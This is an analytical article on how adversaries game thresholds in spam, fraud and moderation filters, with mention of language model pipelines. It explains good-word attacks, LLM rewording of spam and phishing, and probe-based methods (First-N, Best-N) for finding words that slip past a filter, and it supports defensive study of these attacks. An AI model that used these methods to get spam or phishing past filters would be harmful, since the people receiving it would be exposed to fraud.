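# How adversaries game thresholds in spam, fraud and content-moderation filters, and what this means for language model pipelines

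## Scores, thresholds and the review band

Spam filters, payment-fraud systems and content-moderation systems sort emails, card payments and posts in volumes far too large for people to review. The filter gives each item a *score*, a number that should rise with the chance that the item is bad, meaning that the email is spam, the payment is fraudulent or the post breaks the rules. A *threshold* is a score at which the treatment of an item changes, and a *gate* is a score together with its thresholds and the action attached to each range. Many gates also have a *review band*, a middle range of scores that triggers *escalation*, which means sending the item to a person, a further check or a model that costs more to run. A gate produces a *false positive* when it treats a good item as bad and a *false negative* when it treats a bad item as good.

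People who send bad items have an incentive to learn how the score works and to change the item, or the filter, until the item's score falls in a range that suits them. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) credits Dalvi and colleagues with the pioneering study of this contest. Their 2004 paper modelled it as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The problem now also arises in language model systems that use a score to choose which model answers a query (routers and cascades).

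### From an item to an action

Rspamd, an open-source spam filter, checks each message against a list of rules and adds up the weights of those that match. Under the defaults in its configuration file, *actions.conf*, the mail server defers a message for a while at 4 points, marks it as spam at 6 and rejects it at 15. Weights can be negative, and one rule in the documentation subtracts 0.7 points if the sender is on a list of trusted senders. A message that collects 6.5 points from other rules is marked as spam, unless its sender is on that list, in which case its score drops to 5.8 and it arrives late but unmarked.

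Stripe, a payments company, scores card payments from 0 to 99 with a model that uses hundreds of risk factors. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. In the sample payments in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the system authorises a payment scored 23, puts one scored 68 in the merchant's manual review queue and blocks one scored 92. Only some plans include the queue, and without it an elevated-risk payment goes through. Under the newer scheme in Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, the merchant picks a goal, such as maximum protection or maximum revenue, and Stripe manages the block threshold automatically, so it need not be a fixed number.

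Facebook and Instagram use separate systems for prediction and action. One model estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it or, if the case is unclear, sends it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta orders the review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so two posts with the same score can wait for very different lengths of time. The reviewer may increasingly be another model. In March 2026 Meta announced that its AI systems would take over enforcement work from outside vendors over the next few years, though some people would still review content, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* (2026).

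### Where the threshold should sit

The right threshold depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that an item is bad, *C_FP* the cost of a false positive and *C_FN* the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the item then costs *p* × *C_FN* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*).

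The threshold depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) calculated it for three uses of a spam filter. If the filter only flags suspicious mail, the two mistakes are about equally bad and the threshold is 0.5. If it returns a blocked message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, a false positive is worse, say nine times as bad as a false negative, and the threshold rises to 0.9. If it deletes mail for good, they put the ratio at 999 to 1 and the threshold at 0.999. The ratio also affects whether a filter is worth using at all. In *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, an earlier paper from the same group, the filter made a steady positive contribution at ratios of 1 and 9 but was not viable at 999.

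The threshold for refusing a payment should depend on its amount, because a missed fraud costs roughly that amount. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general cost rule and an example in which refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%. It should refuse a $1,000 payment when the probability exceeds about 4%, so most of the large payments it refuses near that threshold will be legitimate.

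Stripe's published figures also suggest a fraud threshold at a probability of one half or lower, well below the 0.9 of the spam example. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that fraud makes up about 1 in 1,000 payments and that the company's filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. A million payments would then contain about 1,000 frauds, and the filter would block about 1,000 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, half of what it blocked would be legitimate. Both published figures are round numbers, so this estimate is rough.

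### Adding a review

Suppose a reviewer who never makes a mistake can examine an item at cost *r*. Reviewing costs less than passing when *r* is less than *p* × *C_FN*, and less than blocking when *r* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. So the gate should pass items with *p* below *r* / *C_FN*, block items with *p* above 1 − *r* / *C_FP*, and review the rest. With *C_FP* = 9, *C_FN* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the review band runs from 0.30 to about 0.97.

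| Probability that the item is bad | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.30 | pass |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.30 | review |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | review |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.30 | block |

The review band lies mostly below the old threshold of 0.9. Without a reviewer, every message scoring below 0.9 passed. With one, a spammer has to get a message's score down to 0.30 before it passes unexamined, which is much harder. This advantage shrinks as the review cost *r* rises. At *r* = 0.6 the band narrows to 0.60–0.93, and at 0.9 it vanishes, because review then costs as much as the worst case of deciding without it. If the reviewer makes mistakes, *r* should include their expected cost as well as the reviewer's fee.

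The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 gave the optimal rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. In the simplest version both errors cost 1 and declining costs *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out how little the rule needs to know: with *c* = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, only that it exceeds 0.8. Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014), in *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, applied the same reasoning to mail, with a third folder for suspected spam and both thresholds computed from costs. (SpamBayes, another spam filter, labels its middle range "unsure".)

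Operators often cannot quantify error costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore sets the two thresholds by capping the share of good items and the share of bad items that go to review. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers may find this more natural, but the caps, like the costs, describe traffic the operator has already seen.

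### Calibration, and how senders break it

The cost rule takes a probability, but some scores, such as Rspamd's 6 points, are not probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90% of the items scored 0.9 are bad. Many filters in use are not calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which many early spam filters used, usually rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the working threshold by experiment. The moderation vendor Unitary warns customers in *How to select thresholds* that its scores are uncalibrated, so a 0.7 for one hateful symbol may not indicate the same probability as a 0.7 for another.

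Checking whether scores are calibrated requires comparing them with outcomes, but when a payment is blocked, nobody learns whether the customer would have disputed it. Stripe modifies the reported score of a small subset of payments so that it can measure how its models perform.

Suppose the operator has done all this well and calibrated the score on last year's traffic. Each day 1,000 emails score about 0.2, and 200 of them are spam, as the score predicts. The gate with the review band passes them all. Then spammers reword 2,000 messages that used to score 0.98 so that they also score 0.2. Of the 3,000 emails at that score, 2,200 are now spam, or 73%. The average loss from passing one is 0.73, more than twice the loss from reviewing it, but the gate still passes them all. The filter hasn't changed, but its calibration no longer holds at 0.2 because the spammers have changed which messages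 have the features that produce that score.

*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) traces the weakness to an assumption behind many learning methods, that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who controls some of the training data or the new data can easily violate this assumption. Naveiro and colleagues explain more specifically that the adversary changes how often each feature appears among bad items, so the frequencies the filter learned from clean data no longer apply.

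Retraining on the new traffic is the obvious repair. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining arrives at a *performatively stable* model, one whose predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them. As the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) emphasizes, these conditions include some smoothness in how the data respond. Traffic from many small senders may well shift smoothly, but it shifts abruptly when one large spammer changes a template used for a million messages.

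Calibration can be recovered after people react to a score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still give predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. But such a score may still be useless to a gate. If spammers imitated ordinary mail so well that the filter could not tell the two apart, the calibrated score for every message would be the overall share of spam, and no threshold could separate spam from ordinary mail.

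### Kinds of attack

Rewording a message is one of several kinds of attack. Barreno's standard classification sorts attacks by what the attacker changes, what kind of failure the attacker wants, and how narrowly the attacker targets that failure.

An attacker can manipulate the items without changing the filter, or can influence the examples the filter learns from (a *training-data attack*). Barreno calls these attacks "exploratory" and "causative". The aim may be to get bad items through, or to make the filter unusable by making it block good ones. This gives four cases. A spammer who disguises a message manipulates the item to get it through. Someone who sends attack traffic that appears to come from an innocent machine also manipulates the items, but wants the filter to block that machine. A virus author can send harmless traffic that resembles an unreleased virus, so that the filter learns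 to accept the virus. A saboteur can make attack traffic look like ordinary traffic while the operator is collecting training data, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary traffic.

Any of the four can be *targeted*, as when a merchant wants a particular competitor's customers blocked, or *indiscriminate*, as when a criminal has fifty usable exploits and needs only one to get in. Barreno treats this distinction as a matter of degree. It matters to the defender because a filter with a very low average error rate can still fail every time on the one item somebody cares about.

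### What counts as gaming

Some bad items get through even when nobody is gaming the filter. If the score is calibrated, a fifth of the items scored 0.2 are bad, and the cost rule already accounts for them. Gamed items differ from these ordinary errors because they gather below the threshold in response to where it is set.

Ordinary drift is harder to separate from gaming, because it also changes what a score means. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, cites a one-month trial in which spam made up anything from 32% to 90% of a day's mail. By Bayes' rule, a message with a 30% chance of being spam on the 32% day would have an 89% chance on the 90% day. Topics change too. Words from the "Nigerian" bank-transfer fraud surged in one week of 2002, and "christmas" surged late in the year. A change in the share of spam is fairly easy to correct with a formula from Elkan, which holds as long as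 the good items and the bad items each look the way they did before. Topical drift and gaming both break that condition, but gaming is aimed at getting past the filter. Fawcett's examples include "v.ia.g.ra" and meaningless HTML comments in the middle of words, which have no other purpose. Naveiro and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who learn that large payments attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. One practical test for gaming is whether the change would have happened if the filter had been different.

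Honest adaptation fails that test, since people also improve because of a filter. Research on *strategic classification*, which studies how people adjust to a decision rule, distinguishes improvement from gaming by cause. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing a feature that affects the true outcome, and gaming as changing one that is only correlated with it. People choose between them based on the effort required and their distance from the threshold. In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), manipulation becomes worthwhile near the threshold, where it is likely enough to succeed. People further away improve if doing so takes little effort, but if it takes moderate effort, improvement is out of reach for those furthest away.

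Suppose a museum sends a monthly newsletter to people who asked for it, and the March issue scores 6.4 on a spam checker, where 6 or more means spam. The editor sees which rules matched, replaces "free entry" with "no ticket needed", cuts an exclamation mark, tests again, and stops at 5.8. A spammer would use the same method. Each test is a *probe*, an item that someone submits mainly to learn how the gate responds.

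By the causal test, the editor is gaming the score, because removing the word "free" doesn't make any reader want the newsletter more. Removing addresses whose owners never signed up would have been improvement, because it changes whether the message is unwanted. But the newsletter was legitimate from the start, so the rewording corrected a false positive. It neither let a bad message through nor blocked a good one, so it was not an attack in Barreno's scheme. It seems best to judge gaming and attacks separately, because gaming describes the method, while an attack also requires a harmful result.

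The editor's rewrite still harms other people. As careful senders drop the word "free", it becomes stronger evidence of spam against the small charity that still uses it because it has never heard of spam checkers. When spammers drop the word too, the rule stops catching them. The operator cannot tell a legitimate message from spam by reading it, because the two can have the same words and differ only in whether the recipients signed up.

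## Good-word attacks on spam scores

In a *good-word attack*, a spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate mail until the message's spam score falls below the filter's threshold. This works on filters that add up evidence from separate words, because enough of the added words can offset the suspicious ones.

### How word weights add up

A naive Bayes filter starts from the odds that any incoming message is spam, which is the share of spam divided by the share of legitimate mail. It then multiplies those odds by one ratio for each word in the message:

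*odds of spam* = *P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate) × the product, over all words, of *P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)

The filter is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word turns up independently of the others.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds of spam are 1. A message contains "refinance", which is 8 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "lenders", which is 4 times as common. Its odds are 8 × 4 = 32, or a 97% chance of spam. The filter blocks it because the odds are above 9, which is equivalent to the 0.9 threshold from the cost example. The spammer then adds "meeting" and "attached", each half as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds fall to 32 × ½ × ½ = 8, and the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged. To also avoid the review band, which began at a probability of 0.30, the spammer would need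 seven such words in total.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the spam words have weights of 3 and 2, each good word has a weight of −1, and the threshold is about 3.17. The two good words lower the total from 5 to 3, which is below the threshold. A maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, also adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold, but it learns the weights differently.

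### Attacks without feedback

A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words are good. Choosing words at random is the easiest method, but it mostly fails. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes a test of POPFile, a naive Bayes filter, that he presented in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified copies got through.

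In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. The SpamBayes filter easily recognised the original as spam. With 50 common English words added, it classified 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and the other 984 as "unsure". With 100 common words, it accepted 943 as legitimate. Dictionary words were less effective. Adding 100 of them made 978 versions "unsure" but got none accepted. CRM114, a filter that also looks at sequences of words, caught every version, and adding common words tended to raise its spam score.

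Graham-Cumming writes in his review that 50 common words were enough to get the message past SpamBayes, but that is true only if "unsure" mail reaches the inbox. He also reports a criticism that the test emails had minimal headers. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, the part of an email that records its sender and route, so SpamBayes had less evidence than in normal use. The test emails were also all versions of a single message, and Wittel and Wu themselves called for a larger test.

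In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many words spammers would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on another 10,000. They set each filter's threshold to block 10% of legitimate mail, then calculated how many added words would bring the median blocked spam message down to that threshold.

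They tried three ways of guessing good words. The first drew random words from a dictionary, and the second used the most frequent words in ordinary English. The third, the *frequency ratio* method, ranked words by how much more often they appeared in ordinary English than in a public archive of recent spam. None of these methods needs access to the filter or to anyone's private mail.

| Words added | Number needed, naive Bayes | Number needed, maximum entropy |
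|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | never enough | never enough |
| Frequent words, USENET posts | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency ratio, Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Frequency ratio, written English | 133 | 305 |
| Frequency ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequency ratio, USENET posts | 257 | 149 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Spammers had already been padding their mail with random words, so unusual words had become weak evidence of spam.

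The best word list for one filter was the worst for the other. A spammer who knew which filter the recipient used would need 112 or 149 words, depending on the filter. Without knowing, the spammer could use the spoken English list, but would need about 256 words to get past both. These figures are estimated from the filters' weights, and some exceed the length of the word list they come from. Even so, the estimation method can't account for a gap as wide as the one between needing 112 words and finding that no number of words is enough.

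A higher threshold makes a filter easier to evade, because the typical spam message needs a smaller drop in its score to get through. Blocking less legitimate mail requires a higher threshold. A limit of 10% on blocked legitimate mail seems high, though some of those errors came from users mislabelling messages. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a limit of 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. An operator who deletes mail permanently, and so wants a threshold of 0.999, therefore has the filter that is easiest to evade.

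### Why the more accurate filter had larger weights

At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it also had much larger weights for a spammer to exploit. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked message through. The strongest good word in the maximum entropy filter had a weight of −0.63, almost two thirds of the total needed, while the strongest in naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13.

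The difference probably comes from how the filters learn. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If "mortgage", "lenders" and "refinance" usually appear together, it still counts them as three independent pieces of evidence. This pushes a mortgage advert's score so far above the threshold that one good word removes only a small part of the excess. Maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to get the labels right, so it can give related words smaller weights and a word that decides difficult cases a very large one. This makes the filter more accurate on ordinary mail but more dependent on a few words that spammers can easily add.

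A spammer still has to find those words. The average good word had about the same weight in both filters, −0.023 in maximum entropy and −0.024 in naive Bayes, and the passive lists found few of the words with extreme weights. Naive Bayes was therefore, if anything, slightly easier to beat by guessing, but maximum entropy was far easier to beat for an attacker who could test words against it. Lowd and Meek also retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to reduce the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail.

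### Personal filters and shared filters

Paul Graham, a programmer whose 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* inspired several early statistical filters, thought spammers would never find the words needed to get past such filters. His filter learned from his own mail and scored each message only on the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 0.5. A neutral word such as "onion" therefore had no effect, however often a spammer repeated it. To offset "viagra", a spammer would need words that strongly indicated legitimate mail for that recipient. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) argued that these are the names of friends and family and words from the recipient's work, which differ for every recipient.

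Someone tested Graham's filter by emailing him his own article about spam, which was full of spam words. The filter gave it the lowest possible spam probability, which supports his account of which words matter. In *Plan for Spam FAQ* Graham explains that words such as "spammers" occurred often in his real mail and never in his spam, so they displaced the incriminating words from the fifteen that the filter used to score the email. Someone who knows the recipient's vocabulary can therefore fool a personal filter completely, though a stranger would find it hard.

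The argument is much weaker for a filter that many people share. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all their Hotmail users, because each user had labelled too few messages to train a personal one, and general English word lists were enough to beat it. Wittel and Wu warned that an organisation running the same filter for everyone creates a "mono-culture" that is easier for spammers to attack. Even Graham advised AOL and Microsoft to start their users off with filters trained on everyone's mail, since the people most likely to answer spam were also the least likely to train a filter. That advice is sensible, but it gives every new user the same initial set of good words.

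Graham-Cumming describes a compromise that Stern, Mason and Shepherd proposed in 2004, which is to move the probability of common words towards 0.5 and rely only on words that an outsider would struggle to guess. A shared filter has few such words, because a word that suggests legitimate mail for one user may indicate nothing for another.

Graham's other premise, that spammers cannot discover a recipient's words, is weaker now. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran an experiment with about 7,700 people at a university, as part of its training against phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password). They searched the web for each person's email address, used language models to turn the top five results into a profile, and had a model write an email based on it. Personalisation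 cost about $0.03 per email. Ten per cent of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing.

The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show how a personal filter would have scored these emails. A web search is also better at finding someone's research field than the names of their children. And three cents is a lot for ordinary spam. Graham mentions a spammer who charged $22,000 to reach 250 million addresses, which is less than a hundredth of a cent each, so personalising every message would cost more than 300 times as much. That cost is negligible for a criminal who wants to get into a company's network. Graham's argument may therefore still hold for bulk advertising but fail for phishing, where a missed message does far more damage.

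### Scoring the parts separately

Good-word attacks work because a filter lets good words offset bad words elsewhere in the message. In 2003 Graham suggested checking whether a message's spammy words all sat close together, or rescoring the message on its HTML alone. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, built a full defence on a similar idea. Their filter splits each email into segments, estimates the chance that each is spam, and treats the email as legitimate only if every segment is. It calculates the chance that the email is legitimate by multiplying together the chances that each segment is.

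If the filter applies this rule to the message with odds of 32, and puts the two spam words in one segment and the two good words in another, the first segment has a 3% chance of being legitimate and the second an 80% chance. The whole email then has about a 2.4% chance of being legitimate, so its spam score is 97.6%, slightly higher than before the spammer added the good words. Under this rule, an extra segment can never lower the score.

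The filter's performance depends on how it splits the email, and Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. *Split-half* cuts the text in the middle. *Split-term* ignores position and sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-like groups, using their frequencies in the training mail. *Split-projection* and *split-subtraction* each derive two segments by comparing the email with the average spam message and the average legitimate one.

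The tests used 36,674 emails in date order, with each filter trained on one batch and tested on the next. Up to 500 good words were added to half of the spam in each test batch, and none to the training mail. The table gives *recall*, the share of spam that the filter caught, with the threshold set so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam.

| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 good words added |
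|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Support vector machine, no splitting | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes, no splitting | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam carried good words, so a recall of 0.5 means naive Bayes missed nearly all of the modified messages, while split-term missed few. The attack was fairly realistic because the simulated spammer didn't know which 500 features the filters used, and only about 10% of the added words were among them. But the word list came from the same email collection as the test messages, including legitimate mail that a real spammer would not have.

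Jorgensen and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, which ignored good words altogether by discarding every segment except the spam-like one. Good words then had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757 because the discarded words had also helped the filter recognise spam.

Split-term caught slightly less spam than plain logistic regression when there was no attack. Because it marks a whole email as spam if one segment looks bad, it could also block legitimate messages, such as an IT department's warning that quotes a phishing email in full. Split-half's recall fell to 0.506 when the spammer scattered good words through the text instead of adding them at the end. When the researchers gave the attacker the training mail and the filter's exact features, and added every available good word to every spam message, split-term's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. Logistic regression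 did much worse, with a recall of 0.057, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

Splitting also depends on the email still containing a recognisably spam-like part. If the spammer rewrites the pitch in innocent language, there may be no such part to isolate.

### Rewording by language model

In *So Far, So Good* (2003), Graham described two ways past a Bayesian filter, adding good words and using fewer bad ones, and thought that only rewriting the message was likely to succeed. He did not expect this to happen soon, because software could insert random words or misspell "Viagra" but could not rewrite a sales pitch in less spammy language: "It would take AI to do that." In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues proposed a mechanical alternative, replacing incriminating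 words with synonyms.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, compared word swaps with full rewriting. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make spam less aggressive and replace spam-like wording, using emails that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught under its default settings. Of the rewritten messages, 9.4% passed with their original headers (apart from anonymised addresses and a new date), and 73.7% passed with headers stripped to a minimum. Replacing suspicious words one at a time from a list of more than 750 got at most 0.4% through. Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per message, and a spammer can send one rewritten message to thousands of people.

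The 73.7% figure calls for caution because it rests on 137 messages. With minimal headers, SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting, and the model refused to rewrite some of the rest. The spam was also almost 20 years old. The contrast between the two results is more useful. It supports the complaint about Wittel and Wu's test emails, because rewriting a message's text doesn't change the evidence in its headers.

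Since then, spammers have adopted language models widely. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that models wrote at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025, and 14% of the emails in which criminals impersonate a business contact. Because nobody can know for certain who wrote a given email, the researchers calibrated their detectors on mail from before ChatGPT's launch, which people almost certainly wrote. Senders seemed to use the models to polish their English and produce many versions of the same message.

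The emails behind these figures came from the security company Barracuda, which had detected every one as malicious. The figures show that filters still catch a great deal of AI-written spam, not that half of all spam now gets through, but they leave out whatever Barracuda missed. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon of Columbia University, one of the researchers, thought the 51% was no cause for worry as long as the spam remained text-based.

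Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of phishing written by language models, ran ten detectors on public collections of emails without retraining them. Nine did worse on text from language models than on human-written text. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than chance, SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31 and Rspamd from 0.21 to 0.19. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53.

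Some of that drop may come from differences between the collections, so Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages. ScamLLM, an academic detector, scored 0.57 when the rewriting mainly swapped in synonyms and 0.01 when a language model could rewrite fairly freely. SecureNet fell from 0.74 to 0.46, while SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. The choice of language model also mattered. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%.

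So no single style of AI writing beats every filter. But the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and a commercial detector, PhishingV3, missed all had fewer explicit signs of urgency and fewer requests to log in or submit information, though the purpose of the email had not changed. In the odds example, this is like removing the words with ratios of 8 and 4, so the spammer no longer needs good words to offset them.

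Newer filters that use language models can also be fooled. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) found that filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two older and smaller models, worked well on ordinary spam but were susceptible to spam that an attacker had deliberately modified. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Cleaning up the text before scoring it helped a detector catch AI-written phishing, but the test used only 88 such emails, which the researchers had picked by hand from about 300.

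The tests on public collections also leave out much of what a large email provider knows, such as a sender's past behaviour. But *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Gmail's filter and the commercial filter Proofpoint lost substantial accuracy on phishing that a language model had reworded, so this extra information may not fully protect a provider. A filter that relies mainly on wording is probably now weak against a spammer willing to pay a fraction of a cent for a rewrite, and headers and links probably matter more for detection than they used to.

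Language models are changing legitimate mail too. In human-written text, Chen and colleagues found that phishing scored higher than honest email on every combination of persuasive techniques they reported, such as appeals to authority combined with friendliness. In text from language models, most of that difference disappeared or reversed, because the models made phishing more persuasive but raised the scores of honest emails even more for most combinations. A filter that learned to treat a warm, authoritative tone as a sign of phishing would now also give higher spam scores to honest emails edited with a chatbot.

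## Finding the threshold by testing the filter

A spammer who can see what a filter does with each message no longer has to guess which words are good. In an *active attack*, the spammer uses the filter's responses to choose what to send next. Often the spammer learns only whether a message passed, not its score. Each result gives at most one bit of information on average, when passing and failing are equally likely, and almost none when one outcome is nearly certain.

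Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment had this problem. A BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) says he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used a web bug, a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the email, to find out which copies arrived. He then trained a second, "evil" filter on the words in the copies that got through, and found a small set of words that could get the message past the real filter.

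He called the attack impractical. If copies got through at the same 0.04% rate as in his test without feedback, only about 4 of the 10,000 arrived. At that rate, each copy sent gives the attacker about 0.005 bits of information about the filter, and all 10,000 together give about 50 bits.

### Starting from a borderline message

Lowd and Meek made each probe more informative by testing messages right next to the threshold. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks. The attacker turns the first into the second one word at a time, removing words that the blocked message lacks and then adding words that it contains, and tests after every change. When the filter first blocks the result, the last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

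In the earlier example, "refinance" and "lenders" had weights of 3 and 2, "meeting" and "attached" had weights of −1, and the threshold was about 3.17. A message with "refinance", "lenders" and "meeting" totals 4, so the filter blocks it. Adding "attached" lowers the total to 3, and the message passes. The attacker can't see these totals but knows that the threshold lies between them. The attacker then tests other dictionary words by adding each one separately to the blocked version. Any word with a weight of about −0.83 or lower will get the message through, so if the message passes, the attacker knows that the added word is a good word. The original spam, which totals 5, would usually still be blocked with the same word added, so the attacker couldn't tell that the word had lowered the total.

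Lowd and Meek called this method First-N because it stops once it has found *n* good words. Their second method, Best-N, looks for the strongest good words. The attacker first finds bad words by adding dictionary words to the version that barely passes and noting which ones make the filter block it. The attacker then adds a bad word and a good word to the barely blocked message. If it passes, the good word outweighs the bad one. Repeating this with different bad words narrows the list to the strongest.

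Both methods can fail. The borderline pair may differ by the word the filter weights most heavily. Few or no other words will then be strong enough to get the blocked version through, and the attacker has to start again from another pair. If every bad word outweighs every good word, Best-N can't rank the good words, though its list is still no worse than First-N's.

Lowd and Meek ran each method 100 times against each of their two filters, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

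| Method | Words, naive Bayes | Probes, naive Bayes | Words, maximum entropy | Probes, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Early probes shorten the word list far more than later ones do. Against naive Bayes, First-N shortens the list by 53 words, using about 58 probes per word. Going on to Best-N removes another 30 words but takes almost 2,000 probes for each. Against maximum entropy, First-N takes about 33 probes per word, and going on to Best-N takes about 5,900. Even so, 4,262 probes against maximum entropy give a shorter list than 62,000 against naive Bayes.

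A spammer could probably manage with fewer probes. In over 60% of runs, First-N found 100 good words in under 1,000 probes. Lowd and Meek also suggest running Best-N only on words with extreme frequency ratios, which would miss a few of the best words but skip most of the useless ones.

### Getting through without learning the whole filter

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) generalized this kind of attack into a problem they named *adversarial classifier reverse engineering*. The attacker has an ideal item, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and any change to it makes it less valuable to the attacker. The attacker also has one item that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other item to see whether it passes. The task is to find an item that passes while losing as little value as possible.

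A family of filters is *learnable* in this sense if the attacker can always succeed with polynomially many probes, meaning that the number of probes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting items. With 1,000 yes/no features, a method that needs the square of that number takes a million probes, while trying every combination takes 2<sup>1000</sup>. If the attacker can only guarantee finding an item whose cost is within a factor *k* of the lowest, the family is *k*-learnable. Despite the name, the attacker only has to find one low-cost item that passes, not reverse-engineer the whole filter.

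Some filters are not learnable. Suppose a filter passes only two of all possible messages, and the attacker starts with the one that suits them less. They can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

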